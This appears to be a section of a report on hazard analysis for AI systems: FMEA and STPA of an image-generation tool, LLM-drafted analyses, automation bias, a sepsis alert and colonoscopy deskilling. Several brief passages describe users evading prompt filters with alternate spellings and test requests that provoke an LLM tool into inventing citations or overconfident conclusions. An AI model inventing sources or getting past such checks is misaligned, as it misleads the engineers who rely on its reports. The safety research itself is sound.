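The failure modes for the integration stage also come close to describing gaming. One is a prompt filter that works for English but misses Arabic written in Latin letters. Another is a filter that nobody updates, so it fails to block prompts with inappropriate language. A third is a filter that rejects harmless prompts. Together, these failures give a user a reason to evade the filter and a way to do it. But the analysis lists each one as a shortcoming of the filter, and the control is for the product team to monitor user feedback. A user who has found a spelling that gets past the filter is unlikely to report it.

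### The filmmaker's storyboard

For the use stage, Rismani and colleagues imagined a filmmaker making an advertising video. They drew on the workshops to divide the work into seven steps: brainstorm ideas, develop prompts, enter them, let the tool generate images, select images, share the storyboard, and revise it after feedback. To keep the FMEA manageable, they analysed only the three steps from entering prompts to selecting images.

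The failure modes for selecting an image were as follows, in slightly simplified form:

| Type | Failure mode | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | The artist finds no suitable image | Dissatisfaction with the images | Images are poor, uninspiring or do not match the prompt |
| Partial | The artist finds only a few suitable images | Dissatisfaction with the images | Images are poor, uninspiring or do not match the prompt |
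| Unintended | The artist selects an image that could harm a particular audience | Dissatisfaction with the images | Safety filters fell short, or training went wrong |

Every row lists user testing or reporting as the control. In the last row, an artist who picks a harmful image may be satisfied with it even though it harms the audience. As written, the row would lead a designer to survey artists about image quality, which would not reveal the problem.

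Most of the other failure modes that Rismani and colleagues describe also concern an artist who cannot get a suitable image. The artist cannot write prompts in their native language, can use only a limited set of words, or receives low-quality images. These problems may affect artists more if the training data represents their culture poorly. The artist would notice all of them immediately.

STPA produced nine unsafe control actions for the same stage, including these:

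| Who acts | Action | Type | What makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Gives the filmmaker requirements | Too late | The requirements arrive later than expected |
| Filmmaker | Enters prompts | Not provided | The tool blocks the filmmaker's choice of words |
| Filmmaker | Enters prompts | Stopped too soon | The filmmaker gives up after the first few prompts produce unwanted images |

Two more concern a client who gives unclear or too restrictive requirements. Another two concern prompts from the filmmaker that lead to dull images or put words in the wrong order for the tool. The last two concern the finished video, whose message may be unclear to viewers or may spread misinformation and encourage unsafe behaviour.

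None of the nine covers dependence on the tool, work becoming more similar, or filmmakers losing creative control. The paper prints three of the 11 use-stage failure modes in full and describes several more, and none of these covers those subjects either. One of the remaining failure modes could, but the discussion of the results does not mention one.

### How "loss of creativity" came to mean missing output

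The omission is surprising because loss of creativity was one of the six losses that Rismani and colleagues derived from what artists and developers told them they valued. The other five were loss of diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The researchers used the same six losses for every scope.

Rismani and colleagues then defined the goal of the system as supporting an artist in creating a video for a client, and the hazards follow from that goal:

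1. The artist cannot create a video.
2. The artist cannot create a video that meets the client's requirements.
3. The video spreads false and harmful information.

They linked loss of creativity to only the first two hazards, so the analysis could identify that loss only when the filmmaker failed to deliver something. A filmmaker who used the tool's first suggestion every time, finished early and pleased the client would not trigger either hazard.

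The evidence suggests that the team could have named the problem with the information it had. The paper's introduction lists a weakened sense of autonomy among the known effects of machine-learning products. The workshop questions covered how artists' process changed when they worked without the models, and whether the models supported or hindered their values. Both methods also allowed an analyst to add a fourth hazard, such as "the storyboard follows the tool's suggestions in place of the filmmaker's own ideas".

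Once the analysis includes that hazard, the analyst can get more from the existing guide phrases. The analyst applied "stopped too soon" to a filmmaker who stops because the first images are bad, but the phrase also fits one who stops because they are good enough. In one possible loss scenario, clients reward speed, so the filmmaker sketches less and after some months finds it hard to start without the tool. A designer could let the filmmaker upload a rough sketch before any images appear, then test whether people keep using that option.

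The FMEA had a different obstacle. It started at the third of seven steps, but dependence would probably show first in brainstorming, the first step. If the team had included brainstorming, it could have listed as a "partial" failure that the filmmaker considers only ideas the tool draws well. The analyst would still have had to regard this as a failure, even though the step had produced a usable list of ideas.

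Homogenised work is harder to analyse with either method. The control diagram for the use stage contains one client, one filmmaker, one tool, one video and its viewers. A thousand filmmakers could each produce a satisfactory video while their videos came to resemble one another. To represent this, an analyst would have to add someone who can observe many users at once, such as the product team, and give that team feedback on how varied the images are. "Loss of diversity" was also on the list, but in the use stage Rismani and colleagues connected it only to false and harmful information.

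The study is evidence about what the two analyses included and left out, not about whether the artists came to any harm. Rismani and colleagues did not follow the artists after the workshops, and some may have used the tool for years without becoming dependent on it.

### Comparing the two methods

The STPA handbook claims that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and much more, at lower cost. This study offers little support for that claim but does not refute it. The two methods produced equal totals, and each took 10 to 12 hours per scope. However, the lists are incomplete, and a UCA may not be worth as much as a failure mode.

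FMEA described in detail how each filter could do too little, too much or nothing. STPA covered many of the same faults and also identified late requirements, missing feedback and unclear instructions from the client. This fits an observation in the 2022 interview study by Rismani and colleagues that an analyst who divides a system into parts has to imagine how the parts interact.

The two methods performed about equally on the three interface problems, though. STPA included the filmmaker in the diagram as a controller, which should have been an advantage, but the analyst used this to examine whether the filmmaker could get the tool to work. The chosen hazards had already ruled out most other questions. If the analyst defines success as finished output, a system-level method can therefore miss a change in the user's behaviour as easily as a component-level one.

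Another weakness of the comparison is that the same person led all six analyses from the same material. Ideas from the FMEA could easily have influenced the STPA, or the reverse. A stronger study would have separate teams analyze the same product, some trained in FMEA and others in STPA.

Rismani and colleagues recommend using both FMEA and STPA. People who know a particular process well, such as the engineers who prepare training data, could carry out the FMEA. STPA needs someone with a view of the whole product and the people around it, and should start earlier because the relationships between parts are often harder to change than the parts themselves. They also advise teams to revise both analyses after significant changes, unexpected failures and near misses. Revising is particularly relevant to dependence, which a team might first notice when it updates the analyses a year after release.

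### Dependence on the analyst

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge how much their results depend on who did the analysis. Four of the six authors had carried out FMEA and STPA in training or industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. All six authors live and work in the Global North. They add that an analyst's professional background and a company's rewards for fast launches can both affect what an analysis covers and how much time it receives.

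The choice of scope probably matters most. The team chose its three scopes partly because enough public information was available about them. It did not analyse how the company evaluates its model or designs its architecture. As the storyboard example shows, a small decision made for convenience, such as starting at step three, can leave out the step where a problem would appear.

Readers also cannot fully check the analysis. The appendix lists the same eight unsafe control actions under both data processing and integration, although the text gives totals of 22 and 16 respectively. It links the use-stage actions to four hazards, while the text defines three. These are probably editing errors, but anyone repeating the analysis would have to guess the missing entries.

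A larger difficulty is that there is no agreed standard for validating such an analysis. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published research and press reports. This comparison can confirm that a listed problem is already known, but it can't distinguish a real new problem from a mistaken one, since neither appears in the literature. They note that full validation is hard because the analysis concerns failures that have not yet happened, and they invite other researchers to criticise the results.

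Researchers could partly judge a team's predictions for an image tool by comparing them with what happened, as in the hospital study of two antibiotics. They could use complaints, usage logs and interviews from the first year after release. Complaints alone would not be enough, because a filmmaker who has grown dependent on a tool that works well has no reason to complain.

### Hazard analyses drafted by AI

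Hazard analysis takes time and expertise, and many software companies have little of either. The practitioners interviewed in 2022 doubted that the methods would fit easily into a fast-moving industry. Several researchers have therefore tried using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, for part of the work.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of stakeholders. With human supervision, the model helped merge the hazards into 50 distinct ones. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

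Hong and colleagues argue that hazard analysis can anticipate societal problems such as deskilling, as well as bias and poor usability. In their example, they planned a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, then realised that nothing ensured an operator would keep checking it once notification fatigue set in. This is emergent user behaviour, like the dropped rounds at the chemical plant, and an analyst identified it in advance. However, the example is an illustration in a position paper, and the team chose only three of the 50 hazards for detailed work. When a model can produce a thousand hazards in minutes, who decides which ones deserve attention affects the result more than who can think of them.

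Early tests of language models' accuracy in hazard analysis had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about unsafe control actions in a water heater. Of the responses, 50 (64%) contained at least some correct and useful text, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. Many contained both, so a reader had to separate the correct text from the incorrect.

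The errors also became more common as the system grew more complex. In the simplest version of the heater, 11% of the words in the responses were incorrect. With valves and a heat exchanger added, the figure rose to 36%. In one response, ChatGPT said that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although incoming water can cool it. Diemert and Weber still found that reading ChatGPT's reasoning often gave them new ideas, even when the reasoning was wrong.

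They tested a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Results from somewhat later models were still uneven. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found in 2024 that about half of the unsafe control actions proposed by ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction. In 2025, S. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP, and 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

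### The argument about anchoring

Siddique is more concerned about hazards missing from an AI draft than about errors in it, which an engineer can correct. People who see someone else's answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI draft will search less widely for other hazards, and calls this narrowing the "competence shadow".

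The argument takes the form of a simple model. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the safety issues in a system, and an AI draft contains 65%. If the engineer could search for the remaining 35% as effectively as before, the two together would find:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.95

Siddique then reduces the engineer's ability to find what the draft missed, for four reasons:

| Reason | Share of ability that remains |
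|---|---|
| The draft's categories limit what the engineer thinks of | 0.8 |
| Checking the draft takes up most of the time | 0.3 |
| The engineer discards some findings because the draft lacks them | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the schedule because drafting is now quick | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, these leave about 0.10 of the engineer's usual ability. The result is:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

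So the engineer and the AI together find 68% of the issues, compared with 85% for the engineer alone.

The fall from 85% to 68% comes from a formal argument. Siddique states that its four values are plausible illustrations, not measurements of safety engineering work. Different values could reverse the result, since by the same formula the draft would improve the analysis if the engineer kept more than about two-thirds of their usual ability. Siddique also says that, with the original four values, the AI must find 74% of issues before the draft stops doing harm, but the formula gives about 84%.

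Siddique compares this arrangement with others. If the engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI for gaps, Siddique's model predicts that they find 90%. If three people and an AI work separately and combine their results, it predicts 88%. The second comparison is less fair because it sets three analysts against one. With a single analyst, the formula for separate work gives about 84%, which is still well above 68% but slightly below the analyst alone.

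Letting people think before they see the AI draft seems sensible even without the numbers, and it takes little effort to try. Siddique also makes the useful point that certification assessors need to know how a team produced its FMEA worksheet, because a carefully considered worksheet can look the same as an AI draft that someone skimmed.

### STPA applied to the analysis tool

An AI drafting tool has hazards of its own if engineers can rely too much on its drafts. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an LLM-based tool for STPA and then applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in their analysis included the language model, the software that checks its output, and an engineer who can override a block on distributing the report.

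The tool is designed to prevent careless omissions. The language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, and ordinary software then creates a grid with a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The grid is therefore complete only for the controllers and actions the model proposed. In the image-tool study, a similar grid would have had no slot for "filmmaker thinks of an idea" unless someone had added that action to the control structure.

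The results also varied with the model, as they do with human analysts. Tetteh and colleagues used five models to analyse a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models gave fairly stable counts across repeated runs, so the differences were probably not due to chance. It is unclear whether a higher count means a better analysis, because no practising safety engineers scored the analyses.

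Tetteh and colleagues analysed the tool itself and identified hazards including unlogged calls to the model, reports issued with unresolved errors, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. They turned the results into 29 principles. Eight apply to the surrounding system and include keeping logs and recording which model version produced a result. The other 21 apply to what the tool writes and include not inventing safety standards.

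To test the principles, the team wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as made-up citations or overconfident conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score rose from 1.03 with no principles to 1.85 with 21 of them. Adding the other eight made no significant difference, which the team expected because single requests do not test the machinery. The team wrote both the requests and the scoring rubric, and the scores rate the text that the tool produced.

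Overreliance depends on what the engineer does with that text. Two of the 21 principles address this by requiring the tool to ask for a review after each major section and to encourage the engineer to challenge its findings. Both are reasonable, but an engineer can approve a section without reading it, and a request that appears after every section may soon become routine. The experiment did not include engineers, so it could not show whether these requirements would make them check more carefully, or for how long.

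### Measuring the effect on analysts

Evidence that people defer to AI comes mainly from work other than image generation. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies findings from medicine and aviation to the review of nuclear safety documents. In controlled studies of clinical decision support, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice.

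Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulators is limited, because they have barely begun to use such tools. Slow document review may reduce the effect, since reviewers have time to think and several people see the same file. It may also increase it, since reviewers come to believe checking is unnecessary after months of accurate output, and each may assume a colleague has done it. Stein describes an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

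Other evidence suggests that experts doing their own work are less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts worked on realistic tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A safety engineer who signs an analysis has expertise and a stake in the result, so the large loss in Siddique's example may well be too pessimistic for them.

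*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, shows how researchers could test for anchoring and automation bias. Participants made one estimate unaided and another with an AI prediction in view. The researchers measured anchoring as the shift from the unaided estimate towards the prediction. They counted a case as automation bias when the unaided estimate was right but the AI prediction and the participant's final answer were both wrong.

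In a version for hazard analysis, some participants would instead have to see the AI draft before doing anything else, because Siddique expects that listing hazards unaided first protects an engineer from anchoring. Researchers could then compare how many real hazards missing from the draft each group found. They would also need a system whose hazards are already well known, ideally from years of incident reports, which Siddique notes companies seldom share with outsiders.

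## Clinical alerts and decision support

Physicians receive AI output as alerts, risk scores, suggested diagnoses and markings on images. Expertise and a stake in the result seem to protect some professionals from automation bias. Physicians have both, so if they over-rely on AI, less expert users probably do too. Medical-device makers routinely list use errors before a product goes on sale, and researchers have begun to measure how well physicians perform when the AI is off.

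The main case is an early-warning system that a hospital in the Netherlands is developing for sepsis in preterm infants. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to this system and two others, and used the experience to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

### The sepsis alert

Late-onset sepsis begins after the first week of life, when a newborn picks up bacteria from its surroundings. It can cause brain damage, organ failure and death. The early symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and a blood culture detects the disease only at a fairly advanced stage. Physicians therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, although early antibiotics have harmful effects.

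The early-warning system uses a linear regression model to estimate an infant's risk of sepsis before anyone suspects it. An alarm is meant to prompt earlier tests, and the physician makes the final decision. When Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed the system, it was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that physicians did not use, so their analysis rests on simulated clinical use. The lead author learned about the project from a published paper and from conversations with a machine-learning developer and a data scientist.

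The analysis has three system boundaries:

| Boundary | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | 5 | 9 | The team wrongly labels a healthy infant's data as sepsis |
| Model development and evaluation | 5 | 12 | Developers settle the design without asking clinicians |
| Clinical use | 3 | 12 | The physician orders a blood culture too late |

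One easily overlooked data hazard is that the training data may include features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. If the model learned from a record of extra tests, for example, it could predict the physician's suspicion instead of the illness, and its alarm would come too late to be useful.

The three hazards in clinical use are that the physician misunderstands the output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. The analyst could have drawn all three from a textbook on diagnosis, but the control diagram contributed something less obvious.

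### How an advisory alert becomes a controller

In an STPA diagram, a controller constrains what something else does, whereas feedback only informs. Rismani and colleagues drew the clinical stage twice because the alarm could be either a controller or feedback.

If physicians are free to use or ignore the system, the physician is at the top of the diagram and has two control actions: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and treating the infant. The alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires physicians to use the system, the software moves above the physician and the alarm becomes a third control action. The hospital's rule gives the software control over part of the physician's work, even though the model and screen are unchanged, the physician still makes the diagnosis, and the vendor may still call the product decision support.

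In the mandatory version, the analyst has to list the software's unsafe control actions: alarms that fail to sound, sound falsely, come late or come too often. In the advisory version, those faults can appear only as reasons for a physician's mistake. Once the software is a controller, the analyst also has to consider what data it has about the infant and who can overrule it. A physician who has just examined the infant may have information that the model lacks, and a strict rule could keep the physician from acting on it.

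A hospital can put physicians in nearly the same position without a formal rule. Suppose it calls the alert optional but asks for a written reason whenever a physician dismisses one. On a busy night, ordering a blood culture may be quicker than explaining why the infant does not need one. A physician who orders a culture only to avoid the form is gaming the hospital's check, but the order will appear in the records as compliance. Rismani and colleagues recognise that the hierarchy can change with patterns of use as well as policy, but their two diagrams cover only the clear cases. Someone would have to return to the ward after launch to notice that the advisory diagram no longer described how people worked.

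### What PHASE adds to STPA

PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA and adapts each of them to AI:

- **Losses and boundaries.** The guideline adds performance-related losses, such as wasted time, and sociotechnical losses, such as privacy, to the traditional safety losses. It draws boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design choices but have little control over what the model learns.
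- **Control diagram.** A component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. Datasets, models and safety filters can all appear in the diagram.
- **Unsafe control actions.** The guideline describes three common kinds: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and breakdowns in coordination between teams.
- **Loss scenarios.** Analysts consider what happens when retraining, updates or wider use change a system faster than its safeguards.

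The STPA handbook already let analysts include losses to any stakeholder, so PHASE's longer list of losses is mainly a prompt. The changing roles and the scenarios about updates add more, since an analyst trained on aircraft could easily assume that both the hierarchy and the software stay fixed. There is still little evidence that PHASE improves an analysis. The same lead author carried out all three case studies and developed the guideline from them, with a pilot among graduate students. Nobody has yet compared a team using PHASE with one using plain STPA.

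The second case study is an artificial pancreas, under development in Canada, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm would choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good results. In this system, the software is a controller from the start, and the patient controls nothing during operation. The only feedback from the patient to the pump or the algorithm in the diagram is the glucose level that a sensor measures. The third case study is the storyboarding tool from the comparison of FMEA and STPA.

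### The missing loss

The supplement to the study lists five losses for the sepsis system: death or injury of the infant, and loss of time, reputation, patient privacy and quality. The main paper leaves out quality. Neither list includes physicians' skill or agency.

The analysis lists overreliance on the algorithm as one reason a physician might fail to order a necessary test or order an unnecessary one. It describes a physician who assumes that an infant is at low risk because no alert has appeared. It also describes alarm fatigue, in which frequent false or low-value alarms lead clinicians to ignore the alerts or switch them off. Alarm fatigue is emergent user behaviour, and the scenario is specific enough about the behaviour and its cause for a designer to act, for instance by changing the threshold. How many false alarms ward staff will tolerate still has to be measured.

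Clinical skill probably dropped out of the analysis early, when Rismani and colleagues derived the losses from what stakeholders value. They counted physicians and nurses as stakeholders, but the values they listed were health and safety, privacy, reputation, quality and efficiency. Interviews with the ward's staff might have added a physician's ability to recognise a sick infant without help. The analyst could also have derived it from patient safety, because a physician who has lost this ability endangers infants whenever the alert fails. None of the three clinical hazards covers that possibility.

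The sepsis list had room for loss of skill, since the guideline suggests four to six losses and allows up to ten. Rismani and colleagues concede that PHASE cannot ensure that an analyst is exhaustive, but argue that an explicit list at least lets others see and challenge omissions. The sepsis list supports this argument, because a reader can see within a minute that skill is missing. A reader would learn much less from an accuracy audit of the model.

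However, the insulin case shows that listing a loss does not ensure that the hazards will cover it. The analysis lists quality of life as a loss, which includes the patient's autonomy, but the only hazards for the working device are that it gives too much or too little insulin. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions at this stage and report that none related directly to social or ethical risks. Neither hazard covers a patient who receives perfect doses but no longer understands their own condition or cannot refuse a dose. Similarly, the storyboarding analysis included creativity in its losses but not in its hazards.

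### Use-related risk analysis of one task

Medical-device makers follow IEC 62366-1, an international usability standard, to examine in more detail what happens when a physician looks at the screen. *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* summarises the standard's definition of usability as the characteristic of an interface that lets its intended users work effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in the intended environment. Makers then use the results in risk management under another standard, ISO 14971, which covers harm from use errors along with other risks.

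The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on human factors in 2016. According to *Towards a conceptual model for the use of home healthcare medical devices*, the guidance models a user who perceives information, processes it and then takes a control action. An analyst can look for errors at each step. The same article notes that ISO 14971 and the 2007 edition of the usability standard do not specify a method for finding hazardous situations, so the manufacturer must choose one.

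A use-related risk analysis is usually a wide table with one row per task. The example below shows one row for the sepsis system, with the columns listed vertically. The entries are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether an infant with mild symptoms needs a blood culture |
| Situation | The infant has early sepsis, but the system has given no alert |
| Perception | The screen looks the same when the model finds a low risk and when it has received no data |
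| Cognition | The physician believes that the system would have detected sepsis |
| Action (use error) | The physician does not order the culture |
| Harm | Treatment starts late, and the infant suffers serious injury or dies |
| Controls | The screen shows when the model last calculated the risk and what data it lacked; the ward keeps its own criteria for ordering a culture |
| Test | Physicians assess a simulated infant who has symptoms but no alert |

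This is an omission error, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* defines as a failure to act because the automation gives no signal. Following an incorrect recommendation is a commission error. For a false alert, the cognition entry would become "the physician assumes that the model has detected something invisible", the action would be an unnecessary course of antibiotics, and the test would pair a healthy infant with an alert.

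The row is useful for finding faults in a display. Breaking the task into perception, cognition and action draws attention to the ambiguous screen, which is missing from the broader STPA scenarios for the same system. A designer can fix that screen before anyone is hurt.

The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled software goes further in this direction. *Impact of the New FDA Guidance (December 2025)*, a commentary by the consultancy Design Science, explains that users of these devices have to interpret an output, understand its meaning and decide how to apply it, and that manufacturers should treat this as a source of use-related risk. Another consultancy, Emergo by UL, says that the manufacturer of a sepsis tool, for example, should test whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert. It also suggests displaying the model's confidence and requiring users to check the output when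 confidence is low. That would help with low-confidence alerts, but it would do little for the infant in the table if the model had confidently calculated a low risk.

A usability test also tends to be short. Like the chemical plant's operators in their first week, a physician who is new to the system may well check an infant it has not flagged. The same physician would skip that check after a year in which the infants it did not flag turned out to be well. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises the regulatory framework for focusing on laboratory settings, and notes that most of the framework's principles predate medical AI.

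### Seven risks for device makers

In 2026, Rebecca Mathias of TU Dresden and colleagues published a guide in the journal *NEJM AI* that addresses some of these gaps. They reviewed usability and safety standards, regulatory guidelines and research on AI in healthcare, and consulted experts. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that they identified seven risks that existing requirements cover only partly. The table compares these risks with the sepsis analysis and with what a single task row can represent.

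| Risk in the guide | Sepsis analysis | Task row |
|---|---|---|
| Users misunderstand an opaque output | Listed as a hazard | Suitable |
| Users trust the system too much or too little | Overreliance and ignored alerts both listed | Suitable for one decision, but not for a gradual change in trust |
| Automation bias | Reliance on silence listed | Suitable, if the test includes wrong output |
| Deskilling | Absent | Unsuitable |
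| Technostress | Alarm fatigue comes close | Only as a cause of some other error |
| Indication creep, or use beyond the original purpose | Absent; PHASE mentions expanded use in general | Only if the team lists the unintended use |
| Errors after system changes or in different operating modes | Absent; PHASE mentions updates in general | Suitable, if the team tests each version and mode |

The guide recommends that manufacturers define who will use a device, in what setting, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system. They should make results easy to understand, fit them into clinical work, and provide training and a safe fallback for system failures. After launch, they should monitor how people use the device, look for misuse and overreliance, and tell users about changes.

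Monitoring after launch is the recommendation most likely to catch a gradual change. The guide's advice is still to be tested in planned pilot projects, so there is no evidence yet that manufacturers who follow it find more problems. Naming deskilling is still an advance on the sepsis analysis, because a team using the guide's list has to write an entry for it.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

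Researchers can test automation bias directly by giving physicians incorrect output on purpose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a randomised experiment in mammography in which a system suggested a score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. For some images, the researchers made the suggestion wrong. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, their accuracy was as follows:

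| Readers' experience | Accuracy with incorrect advice |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong on more than half of these images. The figures compare incorrect advice with correct advice. Correct advice may itself have raised accuracy, so the harm compared with reading without AI could be smaller than the figures suggest. Readers in an experiment also know that no patient depends on their answer.

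The same review reports a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow its incorrect suggestions on difficult cases. A hospital's safety team could therefore see average accuracy rise after introducing such an assistant and overlook a group of patients for whom accuracy had fallen.

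Stein cites a much lower rate for clinicians, but it counts only reversals of a correct first answer, whereas the mammography figures count every wrong answer given when the advice was incorrect. Both kinds of study support stating in a risk analysis that the team cannot assume a physician will catch a wrong output and has to include wrong outputs in its tests. All these experiments used images, and a physician at an infant's bedside has other evidence, such as the infant's colour and breathing, so the size of the effect for a sepsis alert is unknown.

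A task row can represent all of this as a physician, an incorrect output and a decision. A simulator can reproduce all three in an afternoon.

### Detection after the AI is switched off

Deskilling requires a different kind of study, and the best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist examines the colon with a camera while AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can become cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer after the examination.

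Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it. Four centres in Poland introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then assigned colonoscopies at random to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

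| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). All 19 endoscopists were experienced. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance was part of the cause.

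Random assignment should have prevented endoscopists from reserving certain patients for unassisted examinations after AI was introduced, but it does not make the patients from before and after comparable. The mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could account for some of the fall, as noted in the review. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The drop was larger in centres that started with higher rates. That could mean skilled endoscopists had more to lose, but a centre that had an unusually good three months by chance would also tend to do worse later.

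*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no such decline in Norway. The prospective trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that correlates with adenoma detection and does not require laboratory confirmation.

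| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal vs before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The software helped inexperienced endoscopists while it was on, and neither group changed significantly after it was removed. Six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Three inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Patients also differed between phases, and inexperienced endoscopists may improve over two years regardless of AI, which could hide a decline in performance.

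These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' gaze travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. If searching less becomes a habit, it might carry over to the next unassisted patient. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies below both Norwegian intervals, so a lasting effect of that size looks unlikely in the Norwegian setting, at least for polyps of 5 mm or more. A smaller lasting effect remains possible.

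Even the temporary version is serious enough to matter in a hazard analysis. A hospital with AI in only some examination rooms would resemble the Polish centres every day. A sepsis alert is more likely to be on all the time and then fail without warning. Neither study measured performance in the first hours after a failure, and the Norwegian results are averages over a whole phase, which could hide a poor first week.

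Evidence on deskilling beyond colonoscopy is scarce. The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on skill retention, the Polish one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found few mentions of deskilling in the literature and no systematic evaluation of it in prospective studies.

### Why deskilling has no failing task

Suppose a device maker tries to add deskilling to its worksheet. The obvious task to list is "inspect the lining of the colon". An endoscopist whose detection rate has fallen still inserts the camera, withdraws it at a reasonable speed and looks at the screen. Most examinations found no adenoma even before the rate fell, so an examination without a finding looks normal, and nobody in the room knows if the endoscopist has overlooked an adenoma.

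The decline is visible only when detection rates from the two periods are compared. If an endoscopist performed 100 colonoscopies in each period, at the Polish rates about 28 would reveal an adenoma before the AI was introduced and about 22 after. Chance typically moves such a count by four or five in either direction, so the endoscopist's own records would not show whether their detection had declined. The researchers needed 1,443 examinations to detect the change.

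Incident reports can reveal that a physician misread an output, but they are unlikely to help with growths that nobody saw, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of safety reports in which 82% of events involved problems with acquiring data for the AI. Human-factors issues made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients.

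Deskilling also weakens controls that other rows of the worksheet rely on. In the sepsis example, the ward's own criteria for ordering a culture are a control against a missed alert, but they depend on the physician noticing mild symptoms. If physicians get worse at this, the control weakens while the worksheet stays the same, as happened with the rounds at the chemical plant. A log would have revealed the dropped rounds, but a log of examinations would not reveal deskilling, because a deskilled physician still examines every infant.

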